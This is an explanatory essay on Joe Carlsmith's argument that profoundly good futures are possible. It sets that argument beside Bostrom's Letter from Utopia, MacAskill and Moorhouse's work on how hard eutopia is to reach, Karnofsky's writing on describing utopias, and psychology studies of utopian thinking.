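# Joe Carlsmith's "Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia" and the case for taking very good futures seriously

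## What the essay says

*Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia* (2021) is an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about how good life could eventually become. Carlsmith published it in January 2021 on his blog, Hands and Cities, and also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with time and money. He was then a doctoral student at Oxford and a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Levine (2019) introduced him in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* as a researcher on risks to humanity's long-term future. Before joining Open Philanthropy, he had been a research assistant at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he had helped the philosopher Toby Ord with *The Precipice*, a book about the dangers that could cut humanity's future short.

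The essay belongs to longtermist thought. In *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism*, Carlsmith defines longtermism as the view that one of our main moral priorities should be to make the long-term future go better. Longtermists worry a good deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that concept in 2002, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

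Longtermists often argue from the size of the future. Carlsmith did too, in a talk he gave while *The Precipice* was still in preparation. He said that Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million to two billion years, and cited Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^32 future people if humanity settles beyond Earth. He then turned to how good each of those lives might be, a dimension "particularly dear to my heart". The 2021 essay is only about that dimension, and it refers readers to Ord for how many such lives there could be.

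### The thesis

Carlsmith takes the word "Utopia" from Bostrom and uses it for any profoundly good future, without implying a plan for a perfect society. He thinks humanity and its descendants could build such a future, given enough patience and wisdom, in the same sense that laptops were possible before anyone invented them. His one qualification is "modulo certain exotic scenarios", which he does not name.

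The essay makes three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. One is that the laws of physics allow lives far better than any human has yet lived. The laptop comparison fits this claim well, because nobody in 1900 could have built or even described a laptop, yet no law of nature prevented one.

Carlsmith also claims that humanity can get there from here. He compares us to a person who could get hold of some ice cream by the end of next week if they really wanted to. This comparison fits less well than his first, because buying ice cream takes one person and an errand, while Utopia would take a great many people over many generations, and they would have to avoid destroying themselves. Carlsmith does add the condition that we don't "mess up", and the claim depends heavily on it. Most of his argument supports the physical claim and leaves this one to good sense and luck. Someone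 could agree that wonderful lives are possible and still think humanity unlikely to produce them.

Carlsmith's remaining claim is that people grant in principle that the future could be very good but underestimate in practice how good. He thinks they imagine society's glaring problems solved and stop there. In his view, moving from that repaired world to the best possible one would be more like waking up than like leaving a mediocre job for a beach holiday. He made the same point in the earlier talk. After listing present horrors, from malaria and depression to torture and factory farms, he called their abolition a lower bound on how good human life could be and said the upper bound was unexplored.

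Carlsmith asks the reader to recognise this tendency to underestimate the future, but he offers no survey to show that people have it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt*, he suggested a possible explanation. He said that people mostly use talk of utopia to argue about their ideals and politics, so it comes to feel like a fantasy or an empty symbol, and they lose sight of the mundane fact that life could be much better. This seems plausible, but it assumes that people do underestimate the future.

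### Concrete and sublime utopias

Carlsmith sorts visions of Utopia into two kinds, concrete and sublime, and finds a different fault in each.

A concrete utopia is one imagined in specific, human-scale detail. Carlsmith gives the example of a friend who hopes to spend Utopia on top of a giant pile of pizza, playing video games all day, though he can't quite tell whether the friend is joking. Most literary utopias are also concrete. Their people might hold property in common or have freer sexual customs, but are otherwise much like us. Private daydreams tend to be concrete too. People imagine their present lives without the problems, with more of the good parts, and in a favourite style, such as pastoral or punk rock.

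Carlsmith thinks concrete utopias are too small and too familiar. He doesn't mind people using them to feel something about a better world or to think through political options, but he objects to treating them as forecasts. He doesn't share the more usual worry that they sound unattractive once one looks closely, or George Orwell's view that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. Ursula Le Guin's Omelas, a fictional city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child, sounds fairly good to him apart from the child's torment. He also thinks we can learn very little about how good a society could be from our failure to describe a perfect one.

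He illustrates the mistake with a remark by Bostrom that closes the profile in The New Yorker. If the great apes had listed the pros and cons of evolving into humans, they might have included an unlimited supply of bananas among the pros. Humans do now have all the bananas they want, but a description of human life that focused on bananas would leave out nearly everything in it.

Before he mentioned the apes, Bostrom had been talking about a distant future in which trillions of digital minds might merge into a kind of soup. He compared this with religious traditions in which the highest state is to merge with something greater, and said he did not know whether such a soup would be a good outcome. He then brought up the apes as a reason for modesty about judging the best form of civilisation from the standpoint of one limited brain in 2015. Carlsmith uses them instead to make a point about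 scale. The apes, he writes, are wrong not merely about human diets but "about what they're getting themselves in for", and he finds that error exciting.

The comparison supports Bostrom's use more firmly than Carlsmith's. The judgment that evolution gave humans more than bananas is one that humans make in hindsight. An ape's list of cons would have been as incomplete as its list of pros, and would have left out industrial war, for example. The story gives good reason to think that a limited mind will miss most of what matters about a greater one, but Carlsmith needs another argument to show that the things it misses are good.

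Carlsmith's whole criticism of concrete utopias depends on the claim that they mainly leave out improvements in human capacities themselves, meaning better minds as well as better institutions. He thinks the case for such enhancement is extremely strong, provided that people pursue it ethically and very cautiously. He accepts that if our biology and cognition stayed as they are, concrete pictures would have a better chance of capturing what is possible. Some people would deny that a world of enhanced beings should be called Utopia at all. Carlsmith disagrees but sets the dispute aside, and a reader who takes their side will find much less of the essay persuasive.

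A sublime utopia is presented as exceeding what we can now understand. Carlsmith uses heaven to illustrate how it differs from a concrete utopia. A concrete heaven has angels who sing hymns and a reunion with one's family. A sublime heaven is eternal union with God in perfect love, and it is more sublime still if the believer adds that no finite mind can grasp it. The sublime version avoids objections such as "I don't like hymns", but it does so by giving people little to want. (Carlsmith's own response to that objection is that the hymns in heaven could be very good.) Similarly, hell as separation from God frightens people less than hell as literal torture. "Incomprehensibility drains content", he writes, and at the extreme a sublime utopia gives people nothing to picture.

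Carlsmith still favours the sublime vision of Utopia. On Clearer Thinking he said that people should be more conscious of how radically different the best world could be, and he repeated the warning that the vision can fade into blankness. The essay offers a partial safeguard against this. He thinks that however strange Utopia turned out to be, we would recognise in it the thing that first struck us in love or joy or beauty, if we really understood and experienced it. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to apes, since an ape in front of a great painting presumably recognises nothing. The claim depends heavily on the condition that we really understand Utopia, and a person who could fully do so might already have changed about as much as the ape would need to change to understand the painting.

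### Bostrom's letter

The best depiction of a sublime Utopia that Carlsmith has come across is *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a short piece of fiction. In it, a possible future self writes to the reader, addressed as "Dear Human". The writer speaks for a population of possible people, some of them futures of people now alive, some futures of children not yet born, and some artificial persons whom humans might one day create. They ask the reader to make them real.

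The writer admits that words are inadequate to the task, and so begins with the reader's own memory of a moment of bliss. It might have come in love, in a conversation on a terrace at night, or during a prayer that felt heard. In such a moment a person may wonder why life can't always be like this. Within an hour, the "soot" of commuter trains and routine is falling again. The writer grants that the return to normal is a relief, since humans are not built for lasting bliss. The harm comes from forgetting the moment, because the hope of a higher life then shrinks until people stop believing it is possible and finally can't conceive of it.

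To reach Utopia, humans must bring about three transformations:

- **Secure life.** They must overcome the causes of early death, then ageing itself, and in time move their minds to more durable media. The writer regards any death before the heat death of the universe as premature if the life is good.
- **Expand cognition.** The argument here runs through music. We owe music to our ears as much as to the instrument, so there may be other harmonies around us, and whole kinds of value, for which we lack the sense.
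- **Elevate well-being.** An end to misery is not enough for the writer, who also sees an "upside imperative" to bring about enjoyments that no one has yet had. Emotions have functions, however, and anyone who alters them should prune with care.

Bostrom's letter includes the standard objections to Utopia. The imagined reader protests that the quest for it has been a dangerous folly, and the letter's writer replies that this is not a bad way to think about it. The writer fears that the pursuit will bring out the worst in people, and compares them to moths that burn as they fly towards a brighter future. The writer says humans should "go easy" on engineering paradise until they have the wisdom to do it right. The letter offers no blueprint or timetable, and describes Utopia as neither a location nor a form of social organisation.

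Carlsmith mainly takes from this a method he calls extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments, which means noticing the direction in which life moves when it is at its best and supposing that it could go much further that way. Bostrom revised the letter in 2020, but Carlsmith recommends the 2008 text because some of his favourite parts later disappeared or changed. One of the lost passages, which bears directly on his argument, survives in a 2010 text that the blog Qualia Computing reprints in *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*. There the writer tells the reader to look again at some yellowing photographs, and says that they hold "the fading proof" of a higher life. In the 2020 revision, the reader instead wedges a foot in a closing door and feels a faint draught, and the passage no longer uses the word "proof", which Carlsmith thinks is the right notion.

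Carlsmith relies on the reader's own memory rather than on a fictional witness, who couldn't prove anything about the future. That memory is evidence that life can be as good as its best hours, but the argument needs a further step to show that life can be far better than that.

### The charge of religion in disguise

A letter from a future self that promises bliss and something close to immortality invites the standard retort that this is the "rapture of the nerds", a reference to the belief of some Christians that God will one day lift the faithful up to heaven. The Los Angeles Review of Books, in *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, traces the phrase to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. MacLeod was criticizing the idea of the singularity, a hypothetical point beyond which technological change makes the future impossible to foresee. Carlsmith takes up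 the wider complaint that Utopia sounds too much like what people used to hope for from heaven, and that it would be better to be realistic.

The first part of his reply is that nothing supernatural is involved. His argument depends only on the claims that something happens in brains and bodies during the best moments, that it is movement in a direction we care about, and that physical systems could move much further in the same direction. It doesn't require believing that ecstatic moments reveal truths hidden from science, that any particular technology is close, or even that realism about consciousness is true. If people ever build Utopia, it will be a specific physical world, with its own frictions, its own ways to share resources and settle conflicts, and limits on what anyone can do. Carlsmith doesn't promise that it would be perfect or last forever. On Clearer Thinking he said that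 he finds the idea of heaven as an endlessly deepening journey very compelling, but that Utopia could offer only a long journey because its resources would be finite.

In the second part, Carlsmith accepts the resemblance to religion and defends it. He thinks hope, wonder, humility and a sense of purpose, all familiar from religion, are also fitting responses to Utopia. The joy and wisdom available there would transcend us as we are now, though not nature. Humans have developed ways to point beyond themselves like this mainly in religious traditions. People who dislike such attitudes can do without them, but he asks them not to narrow their sense of what is possible just because the larger possibilities sound religious.

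This reply answers the charge of supernaturalism well, but it answers the charge of wishful thinking much less well. A belief is wishful when people hold it because they would like it to be true, and they can hold such beliefs about ordinary physical things, such as next week's lottery numbers. The fact that Utopia would have resource disputes doesn't show that its admirers reached their view by weighing evidence. The second half of the reply may even strengthen the suspicion, since people who feel hope and wonder towards a thing have a motive to go on believing in it. Bostrom's letter doesn't help either. Its writer disowns "the power of wishful thinking" only as a means of getting to Utopia, which leaves open whether people believe in Utopia because they wish for it.

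Carlsmith asks his readers for the best arguments that the sublime picture oversells what is at stake, and he offers his own best guess at how it might fail: human values may turn out too small for us to care about anything so different. People who are thinking wishfully don't usually do that. He also makes no forecast, so wishful thinking has less to distort. His view that good futures are possible can be judged on evidence about minds and matter. His view that they are "actually open to us" is more vulnerable, because hope could easily take the place of the arguments he leaves out about how humanity would get there.

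### What the essay leaves open

Carlsmith offers no design for Utopia and thinks it would be a mistake to spend much time on one now. He would leave that task to "a species much wiser and safer than we are at present". He grants that attempts to plan and build a perfect society have gone very badly, at worst horrifically. He thinks people today can protect the possibility of Utopia, which brings him back to living and working in the present. The essay gives neither a date nor a probability. The earlier talk gave no probability either, though in it Carlsmith called a vast and flourishing future likely enough to take seriously and said that we have "a real chance" if we get our act together.

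The essay mentions artificial intelligence only in passing. While explaining why concrete utopias are too small, Carlsmith describes a "vastness of mind-space aesthetic", a habit of thinking about possible minds the way cosmology teaches us to think about distances, as something that can get extremely big. Someone with this habit thinks an advanced AI is to a human as a human is to an ant, where others might think of the mathematician John von Neumann beside Homer Simpson. Carlsmith says the same aesthetic underlies many worries about AI, then returns to the quality of life that such a large space of minds might contain.

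## How much better life could be, and how hard that is to reach

Carlsmith thinks the space of possible minds contains far better lives than ours, and he argues for this from the best moments people have already had. In steps, the argument is:

1. People have had extraordinarily good experiences, so life can be at least that good.
2. Small changes in brain chemistry or company are enough to produce these experiences, and the human brain is nowhere near the limits of physics.
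3. In such moments, life moves along some dimension that people care about.
4. Brains, or other physical systems enough like them, could move much further along that dimension.
5. So life could be far better than anyone has yet found it.

Carlsmith regards the first step as close to proof. He is less sure about how much further life could go, writing that "we basically know" but admitting that this falls short of strict proof.

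On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Carlsmith gave more evidence for the first step. He said that relationships and communities can also change in startlingly good ways, and that quiet moments count as well as dramatic ones. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that psychedelic experiences show that much better experiences are possible. Carlsmith agreed that they do for some people, but he didn't want to rely on them because they raise doubts about whether the experience is authentic. He thinks ordinary love, music and dancing are enough. This makes the first step hard to deny, since most readers can check it against a memory of their own.

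Such moments can also come from very small causes, such as a slight change in brain chemistry or a certain mood in a group of friends. Carlsmith calls these "underpowered" ways of making life better. The human brain has some 100 billion neurons, uses about 20 watts and sends signals at most a few hundred metres per second. If such weak causes can do so much in such a limited organ, he reasons, a serious and careful effort ought to do far more.

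But when a small change has a large effect, a bigger change won't always have a bigger one. Pressing a light switch harder doesn't make the room brighter. Evolution may have set a limit on joy that nobody can exceed without rebuilding the brain. Carlsmith does have rebuilding in mind, so this objection doesn't defeat him, but it makes a wonderful evening with friends weak evidence about what a different brain could do. Comparing ants, mice, monkeys and humans gives him better evidence, because their brains differ.

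The argument also needs a dimension along which more keeps being better, and Carlsmith doesn't name one. He only wants to remind readers how surprising it is to find that something they care about can vary far more than they knew. Leaving the dimension unnamed makes sense, since people's best moments differ, but it also leaves open where the improvement stops. A bath gets better as it warms up, but only to a point, even though physics allows much hotter water.

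This is where I would expect most doubters to part from Carlsmith.

Facts about the brain's neurons and power use can show that a much larger range of minds is possible, but not that the range of value is larger too, because that depends on what is worth caring about. Carlsmith sees this problem, since his best guess at how he might be wrong is that "our values are small". He uses figures about the brain to support the physical side of his argument, but offers no comparable argument about values.

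The best evidence for Carlsmith's view is probably that people who discover a new height in love or music often find that it matters more than they expected, and isn't just unfamiliar. So people have been able to value the best experiences anyone has had so far, but nobody has come very far toward the kind of life he describes.

### From a good moment to a good society

Even if single moments could be extremely good, we still wouldn't know how good a whole life could be. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Carlsmith was reluctant to describe Utopia as one's best moment made permanent, and he used such moments only to hint at how good life could be. A life also contains projects and friendships that take years, and constant ecstasy might leave little room for them.

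Greenberg described a study at Johannes Gutenberg University in which researchers contacted people at random moments and asked whether they would include that moment in a playlist of experiences to replay forever after death. About 70% of the time, people said no. If people could make most of their hours as good as the other 30%, their lives would be much better, even if no moment were better than the best they already have. That would still fall short of the vast improvement Carlsmith has in mind.

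A good society is even harder to reach, because what is good for one person can harm another. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks the strongest heuristic argument against utopian futures is that everything so far has had flaws. Free exchange of information on the internet should have made society wiser, and to some extent it did, but it also brought echo chambers and malware. Nobody has ever seen a utopia, so he thinks predicting one is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary arguments. Carlsmith could accept most of this, since he makes no prediction and expects Utopia to have frictions of its own. Tomasik's examples are reasons to doubt that humanity can reach Utopia, but they don't affect how good life could be.

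### A pleasant future that falls short

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill made a much more detailed case against easy optimism in August 2025, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. (Forethought is a research group concerned with the long-term future.) They suppose that humanity survives but that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, and ask how many of the resulting futures would come close to the best. They define three terms:

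- A **best feasible future** is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.
- A **eutopia** has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
- A **mostly-great future** has at least 50% of that value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Without a scale like this, it is hard to know what "half as good" means for the whole future.

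MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, they compare the certainty of this future with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best outcome and otherwise ends in human extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the certain future, which would give common-sense utopia a value above 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best outcome is 1. They conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

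Their reason is that even this society could contain a moral catastrophe, meaning a very large loss of value, whether or not anyone acts wrongly. The people living in it might never notice. For example, if a bigger population of happy people is better, a civilisation confined to one solar system could miss out on nearly all the value it could have achieved, and the people it failed to create would not exist to object.

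If people own digital minds as they now own software, the minds may live far worse lives than they could have, even if they don't suffer. But if people give them full voting rights, a fast-growing digital population could soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on any view that gives human values special importance.

How good a future would be also depends on what makes a life go well. The main theories of wellbeing mostly agree today about how to improve people's lives, because health and money help on all of them. They could disagree about an advanced civilisation that filled the world with machines that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth. That world might be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but almost worthless if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves.

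Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take sides on these questions. They argue that there is often no safe option that would turn out well on most reasonable moral views. This is a good answer to complacency, but moral disagreement about a future shows only that it would be a catastrophe if certain views were correct. They still need to argue that the correct view is likely to be a demanding one.

### When factors multiply

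To explain how one mistake could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

The loss can also be large when nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose the value a society achieves is the product of its scores on ten independent factors. A society that scores 0.8 on each achieves 0.8^10, or about 11% of the possible value, and one that scores 0.5 on each achieves about 0.1%.

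In the Forethought essay's toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product of N factors is 2^−N, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future better than three-quarters of the others has a product of only 0.034, about 7% of the roughly 0.48 reached by a future at the 99.9th percentile.

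These results assume that the factors multiply and vary independently. A happy society with little diversity seems to have lost something, but it is less clear that it has lost nearly everything. And a wise society would probably get many things right at once. In the discussion below MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Moorhouse noted that stronger correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future, even if the expected value of each factor stays the same. For instance, if all five factors in the toy model always took the same value, the expected product would be about 17% instead of 3%.

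The model also has no room for futures worse than extinction, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number. A civilisation that spread suffering across the galaxy would belong well below zero. In *Better Futures*, the introduction to the series, MacAskill (2025) says he focuses on improving good futures, though he accepts that preventing astronomical suffering might be the top priority on some values. That is a reasonable way to limit the subject, but it means the model's average is not an estimate of how good the future will be.

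### Whether value has a limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the factors multiplying. They start by asking whether there is any limit to how much value a world can contain.

Suppose value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. People would also have to use the resources in the right way, since the best uses may be far better than almost all others.

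Here Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on the same kind of evidence as Carlsmith. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. They doubt that either man meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though it is hard to know what people mean by "twice as intense". They point out that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, so the best experiences of more complex minds could be much better.

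The better the best feasible future is, the harder eutopia is to reach. Suppose, for illustration, that a fixed-up version of our world is worth 10 units. If the best feasible future is worth 20, the fixed-up world achieves half of that and counts as mostly great. If the best is worth 10,000, it achieves only 0.1%. MacAskill thinks the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures. Carlsmith similarly thinks a fixed-up world differs from the best one as sleep differs from waking. Readers who accept Carlsmith's view of how good the future could be therefore have more reason to think that humanity will fall far short of it.

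Things look different if value has an upper limit, but not always. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe holds a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. Someone could instead place a low limit on the difference that humanity makes. Whether eutopia is then easy depends on how good and bad things combine:

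- **Counted separately.** A civilisation might spread across all 10^22 stars within reach and come very close to the limit on good things. If common-sense utopia around one star already gets halfway to that limit, and bad things count equally, then one star system's worth of bad things is enough to stop the future from being mostly great.
- **Counted together.** If people first subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to what remains, a wide range of futures can be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, partly because one extra happy star system could turn a world in which millions of galaxies of good and bad exactly cancel out into a mostly-great one.

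How convincing this is depends on how implausible one finds low limits, and preferring common-sense utopia to the 10% gamble is some evidence for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a person who gives equal credence to three moral views, two of which value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one at 0.0001. A simple average is about 0.53, enough for common-sense utopia to count as mostly great. They reject that average because it assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. They admit that comparing moral theories is very difficult and don't draw a strong conclusion.

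A low limit on value would make eutopia easier to reach, and it is one way Carlsmith's fear about small values could come true. But his fear is about the depth of experience, while a limit on total value can also apply to the number of good experiences. A person could believe that no experience will ever be much better than today's best and still want as many good experiences as possible. On that view, eutopia would still be hard to reach.

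MacAskill has since developed a theory with the philosopher Christian Tarsney on which near-copies of existing lives or experiences add less and less value (MacAskill 2026, *The Saturation View*). If we simply add up wellbeing, the best use of fixed resources could be endless replicas of a few beings, and the theory avoids this result. According to a newsletter version, Forethought's *The Saturation View*, the theory also implies an upper limit on total achievable value, because there are only so many kinds of experience to have. One reader, Tobias Häberli, objected that a deeply happy life would add almost nothing if enough similar lives existed elsewhere, and that one more person's torture could hardly count. MacAskill accepts that the theory has implications in very bad worlds that are hard to accept. The theory also wouldn't obviously make eutopia easy to reach, since a future might need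 an enormous variety of good experiences to get near the limit.

### Aiming at a narrow target

A narrow target can still be a likely one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection also produced wings more than once. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where they ask whether people will aim at the best futures and reach them.

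They doubt that most people will come to hold the right values and act on them. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them have no desire to follow them. If there are none, people who reflect carefully may still reach different conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

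Self-interest probably won't be enough to reach the best experiences either. They may be too alien for people pursuing their own good, just as a bat couldn't understand what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. If so, somebody will have to want those experiences for the sake of other beings. The comparison with bats is a problem for Carlsmith's belief that we would recognise in Utopia what first moved us in love or beauty. If he is right, ordinary human longing is at least a rough guide to the best experiences.

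Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people with different values. People who would be content with common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. In such bargaining, however, one group could threaten to create suffering to extort resources from people who care about preventing it. If groups carried out even a few of these threats, they could destroy much of the value that trade had made possible.

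MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He moved closer to 10% after considering the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after further analysis. These figures are judgments, not the output of a model, but the increase is large. It came from thinking about what people might do rather than from broadening the definition of a great future.

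In *Better Futures*, MacAskill uses illustrative figures close to his own views: humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and if it survives, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would gain 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future ideal if humanity survives would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), 36 times as much.

In the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Carl Shulman objected that if value is so fragile, any improvement will still leave many other factors wrong, so even a tenfold gain would amount to almost nothing. He thinks far more is at stake in worlds where people would systematically get things right and the main task is to prevent a catastrophe from stopping them. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors, and that Shulman's point holds if there are 100 but perhaps not if there are five.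 The arguments for a narrow target don't settle which number is closer to the truth.

A low percentage can also make a future sound worse to live in than it would be. In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to question Moorhouse, who warned of a potential "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill measure value. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, but Moorhouse stressed that the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be entirely real.

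## Whether picturing a good future works, and whether it moves people

Even if a very good future is possible, it may be hard to describe one that anybody wants. Orwell's complaint about permanent happiness comes from a 1943 essay for the magazine Tribune, which he signed "John Freeman". He thought Charles Dickens was almost unique among modern writers in picturing happiness convincingly, which Dickens did by describing Christmas, a happiness that lasts only a day.

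### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, argued in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (December 2021) that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. In his view, they sound dull because people find meaning in struggle and friendships often grow out of shared trouble and jokes at somebody's expense. They sound homogeneous because a detailed picture shows one way of life, and a reader who imagines everybody living that way starts to suspect coercion. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

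Karnofsky tried this on himself with a summary of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, eat well and have plenty of time for music and tennis. Almost every sentence described an improvement, but he pictured fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. By the time he read about the communal child-rearing and the taboo on saying thank you, the place reminded him of Aldous Huxley's dystopia *Brave New World*.

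He doesn't conclude that such worlds would be bad, because a description of the present could easily have horrified most people a thousand years ago, and he thinks life has probably improved a great deal since then. Horror at a description is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a world would be bad, though some of what Karnofsky felt about *Walden Two* looks like a sound objection to a community that polices gratitude.

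One way around the problem is to promise freedom without giving details. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which people could start communities and leave them at will, and Karnofsky counts Bostrom's letter as another abstract utopia. But readers can't picture such a world, so it doesn't move them. Carlsmith had run into nearly the same dilemma with concrete and sublime utopias, but he thinks the concrete ones are too small, while Karnofsky thinks they put people off.

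### What several hundred people liked

A few years earlier, Karnofsky had collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people online to rate them on a five-point scale. No full description averaged 4 or higher. Single properties did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and an end to discrimination by race or gender all scored 4.5 or more.

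The most popular utopia let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. This surprised Karnofsky, because most of his respondents were on the political left, and a utopia centred on government did very badly. The winning description also promised that everyone could afford whatever they wanted and had strong friendships, so its popularity can't be credited to freedom alone. A version without the closing promise of happiness and wealth still came third.

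An informal poll like this measures how much some paid volunteers like certain paragraphs, and another writer might have described the same worlds more attractively. An average below 4 could also mean that everyone was mildly pleased, or that half were delighted and half appalled. Karnofsky's point about homogeneity suggests the second. The gap between single properties and whole societies is easier to interpret. There is little to dislike in "no one goes hungry", which mentions no tradeoff, and each further sentence gives readers another chance to object. The poll is decent evidence that people agree more readily about which evils to remove than about how to live afterwards, but poor evidence about how good any of those lives would be.

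### Four doors

In a second essay, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky gives up on finding one picture that pleases everyone and describes a range instead. At the conservative end is today's world without cancer, which hardly anyone would oppose or find inspiring. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, and many people would call that a dystopia.

In between, Karnofsky describes a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, and where art and games are far more ambitious than ours. One "song" takes the listener through fifty years of a simulated life, including a marriage and its painful end, and finishes in a bar where the band is playing exactly the right tune. People in this world still fail, envy each other and argue about taste. In a more radical version, people are also much calmer emotionally, and he admits that it already sounds a little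 duller.

Karnofsky then imagines a waiting room with four doors, which lead to an improved version of today's world, the world of pure pleasure and the two in between. Each person picks a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, someone might choose to forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. Anyone can design another world and add a door. He finds this arrangement fairly plausible and satisfying, although he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds alone.

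The doors handle the problem of homogeneity well, since nobody has to live in someone else's paradise. But much of what people value is other people, and a woman who wants the third door may have a husband who wants the second. The waiting room is also abstract in the way Karnofsky complained about, though it helps that readers have already seen what is behind the doors. He gives no scores for it, so we don't know whether it would have done better in his poll.

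Karnofsky thinks the world will improve through many separate decisions, not through someone building a utopia from a description. He also thinks that people who live through changes one at a time may be comfortable with a result that would have appalled them at the start.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith is less worried than many people about the difficulty of describing Utopia. On Clearer Thinking, he imagined Bostrom's apes debating whether unlimited bananas would get boring or make them slothful. The apes would learn almost nothing about human life from this debate, and he thinks we learn about as little from arguing over whether Utopia would be dull. Greenberg suspected that science fiction has so many dystopias simply because stories need conflict.

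This reply is a good defence of the claim that a profoundly good future is possible, since the apes' failure to describe human life was no evidence that such a life was impossible. But it doesn't support the idea that thinking about Utopia will move anyone to act, because an ape who can't imagine anything better than bananas won't work for anything better.

Carlsmith's method of extrapolating from one's best moments might work better than a description of a good future, because remembering those moments already stirs feeling. That is a guess about psychology, though, and psychologists who study utopian thinking have mostly tested other things.

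### Imagining an ideal society

In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) ran three studies on how thinking about an ideal society affects ordinary people. They drew on the sociologist Ruth Levitas, who thinks utopias can make people want to change society, make them more critical of it, or offer an escape that compensates for its faults.

The first study used questionnaires from 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who valued utopian thinking and did more of it were more eager to act for social change, but they also found escapist daydreams more appealing. They were more critical of their society in two of the three samples, but not in an American sample from just after the 2016 presidential election.

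In the second study, the researchers asked 201 Americans how willing they were to do things such as volunteer, donate or talk to friends about the need for change. Three groups first wrote for a few minutes about their ideal society, while a control group went straight to the questions. Those who wrote averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, and the control group averaged 4.34. The difference is 0.34 standard deviations (*d* = 0.34), which psychologists usually consider small to medium. Those who wrote were also less satisfied with society (*d* = −0.45) and less inclined to think the system fair (*d* = −0.50), but they were no more drawn to escapism.

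The third study was about the order in which people think about a good future and current reality. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues had found that people who only fantasise about a good future for themselves, such as better grades or weight loss, tend to put in less effort and are less likely to get what they want. Fantasy helps if people picture the good future first and then the reality that falls short of it, which Oettingen calls mental contrasting. The benefit disappears if they picture the reality first.

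Fernando's team tried this with whole societies in a study of 197 people. Participants who described their ideal society and then their present one were more willing to act than those who wrote only about present society or an ordinary day. Those who described the present first were no more willing than these controls. Both findings match Oettingen's results, but people who wrote only about the ideal society were just as willing to act as those who went on to contrast it with the present. Fernando's team suggests that people make the comparison without prompting when they think about utopia. That may be right, but the team proposed it after seeing the results, so mental contrasting remains a plausible explanation that needs a more direct test.

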